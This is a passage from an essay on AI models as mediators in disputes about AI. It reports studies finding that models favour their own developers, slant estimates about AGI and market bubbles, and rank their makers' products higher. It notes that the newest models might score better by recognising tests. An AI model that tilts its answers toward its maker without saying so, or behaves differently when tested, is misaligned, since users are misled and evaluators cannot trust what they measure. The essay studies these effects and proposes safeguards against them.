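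Language models do give substantial estimates of the danger. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' estimates of the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. Almost all the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

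Whether 10% is neutral depends on how one measures distance. In the 2023 forecasting project, which asked a similar question about the period to 2100, the sceptics ended at 0.12% and the worried participants at 20%. The models' figure is about ten percentage points from each. As a ratio, it is half the worried estimate but more than 80 times the sceptical one. A sceptic would have good reason to see a mediator that started from 10% as an opponent. Switching models would hardly help, because their estimates are so close together.

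### How models treat criticism of their makers

Many arguments about AI harms, like the dispute over handing decisions to AI, are about particular companies. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models treat their own developers more favourably. The study collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models from those companies discuss the stories in response to 25 kinds of question. Other models scored how favourable each answer was to the company.

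The researchers adjusted for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was in general. They then estimated how much more favourable a company's models were to that company than these differences would predict. The estimate has a maximum of 1, for a model that is entirely favourable to its own maker and entirely unfavourable to the rest. The last column converts the estimate to points on the judges' five-point scale.

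| Developer | Favouritism toward itself | Points on the judges' scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 |

The first four results are statistically significant and the last three are not. In one of the more extreme examples, Grok 4.3, an xAI model, read a blog post about Grok looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. When asked how the user should change their behaviour toward xAI, Grok 4.3 said no change was needed.

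An effect of 0.14 or 0.19 points is too small to notice in one conversation, but it would push every summary the model wrote in the same direction. At all four companies, the newest models showed the least favouritism. They may be fairer, or they may be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the effect.

Betley and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern. In one test, the user shared a post by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, arguing that they will not lead to AGI. The post tagged an AI company, and the user asked how likely *any* company was to reach AGI with language models. The tag should have made no difference, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when it named Anthropic, and their reasoning seldom mentioned this. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

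In another test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked whether the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability of a burst if the company was Anthropic, GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini again leaned slightly against Google. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's page for *Value Leakage* objected that the researchers had used only three wordings of each question, that Claude's estimates were as low for Google as for Anthropic, and that Gemini also gave Anthropic the lowest estimate of all. This weakens the case that Claude's answers in this test reflect loyalty, because another company's models seem to favor Anthropic too.

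A model that shows no bias on one test may still show it on another. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ranked their own company's products about 0.2 places higher than benchmark scores justified, although Finke and Casper had found no favouritism in Google's models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models also favoured themselves when judging job candidates, proposals for security software and medical chatbots. None of these studies had a model mediate between a company and its critics, which would be the most direct test.

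### Consultations about AI

Several organisations have already asked the public about AI, often with a developer as sponsor or partner.

| Consultation | Who was behind it | What it asked | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum on chatbots, October 2023 | Meta, as sponsor | How chatbots should give advice and interact with people | A record of how opinions changed |
| Alignment assembly on AI behaviour | The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic | Which principles the public wants AI to follow | A "constitution" used to train a model |
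| Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | Stanford and six companies | How people should use agents and where they see value in them | Published findings and plans for another forum |
| Snohomish County assembly | The county, with two civic organisations | How local government should use AI | 35 of more than 50 proposals approved |

The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, designed and ran the chatbot forum with Stanford University. It involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL, a research centre at the university. Democracy Technologies reports that the two sessions covered principles for the advice chatbots give and for how they deal with people. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, found that people who used chatbots and people who didn't moved toward each other's opinions. Participants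 questioned competing experts, so this result doesn't show what an AI mediator would have achieved.

The Anthropic project had the clearest result. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes how about a thousand representative Americans helped write the principles on which the partners trained a model. The non-profit also ran a pilot with OpenAI, which Andresen (2023) describes in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* on OpenAI's forum. Taiwan joined the assemblies in May 2023. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Alignment Assemblies* gives the goal as helping the country reach a public consensus on the needs and risks of AI, so the ministry was aiming for agreement before anyone knew how much already existed.

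The 2025 forum came closest to AI mediation because its 503 participants in the United States and India met on Stanford's AI-assisted platform. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* lists the companies as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and non-profits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these with safeguards such as approving an action before it became final.

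Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these findings and names no product that changed as a result. Neither Meta nor Stanford says who paid. The forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them, so participants who thought companies should not release agents yet had little chance to say so. The vetting could make the briefing fair, but it couldn't show whether participants agreed about releasing agents, because the forum didn't ask them.

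### What people could do with a finding of agreement

The forum's result on risky tasks shows how easily a finding can lose its conditions. "The public accepts AI agents in medicine if patients approve each action" could become "the public accepts AI agents in medicine". A company selling these agents would benefit from the shorter version, and anyone who objected would seem to be arguing against the public. Campaigners could misuse agreement that AI must be safe in the same way.

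Telling people that they all agree can end an argument before they have discussed what divides them. It can also lead them to expect more action than will follow. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) describes how Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for AI to improve more slowly. Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Yet Landemore and Tang expect the race to continue, because each company and government fears that the others won't hold back.

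They compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everybody stays at their post, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. All of them prefer the stag, but each takes the hare if they doubt the others. So the executives could sincerely agree about the pace of AI and still not slow down. They would need a way to check on one another, which a finding of agreement doesn't provide.

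Attributing an inferred position to a named person is a more personal harm. At the 82% accuracy of Agora's predictions, a mediator that published a predicted vote for each of 1,000 people would misreport about 180 of them. Some would never see the mistake, and those who did would have to publicly deny something they had never said. The mediator would be misattributing positions, which it was supposed to correct, while appearing neutral. Inferred positions should therefore stay private until the person has confirmed them.

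### Design choices

The evidence supports some safeguards better than others.

| Design choice | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| People confirm or correct what the mediator attributes to them | The peacebuilders voted on every final statement, and colleagues' answers exposed bad questions in the meeting study | Whether hostile strangers would take the trouble |
| The model doesn't see the names of people or companies | Betley and colleagues changed models' grades by changing the labels on texts | Whether the text gives the names away |
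| The model comes from a company that is not involved in the dispute | Finke and Casper found favouritism at four developers | What to do when the dispute is about AI in general |
| The published result shows remaining disagreements and each side's confidence | The joint essay's qualifications mattered when one of its predictions failed | Whether readers and journalists would repeat them |
| An organisation independent of developers runs the mediator | Landemore and Tang's argument that rivals won't trust a checker whom a company has engaged | Whether the results would differ |

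Hiding names has the second most direct experimental support, after confirmation. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents answers that had all come from one model but were labelled with different models' names. The agents gave higher marks to answers labelled with the names of stronger models. Claude Code also preferred answers labelled as Claude's to those labelled as GPT's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets. Finke and Casper's judge models, which weren't told which company's model had written an answer, showed no favouritism. Telling the agents to be fair was less dependable, as it removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

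A mediator independent of AI companies would be hard to build. A university could run one, but it would probably have to use a company's model, and the tests of company loyalty suggest that the bias is in the model itself. Outsiders could check a model that anyone can download, but DeepSeek's downloadable models showed more favouritism than Anthropic's. Using models from several companies would help to cancel loyalty to any one company, but not views that all the models share, such as enthusiasm for AI careers or a 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

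Researchers could compare these designs in one experiment. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a study in which more than 4,000 Americans discussed a policy topic, such as tax reform, with one of six models, while a control group talked to a model about travel. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, where people discussed the same topics with one another. In a version about AI harms, researchers could randomly assign people to mediators built on different companies' models, with and without names visible. They should also question everyone privately beforehand.
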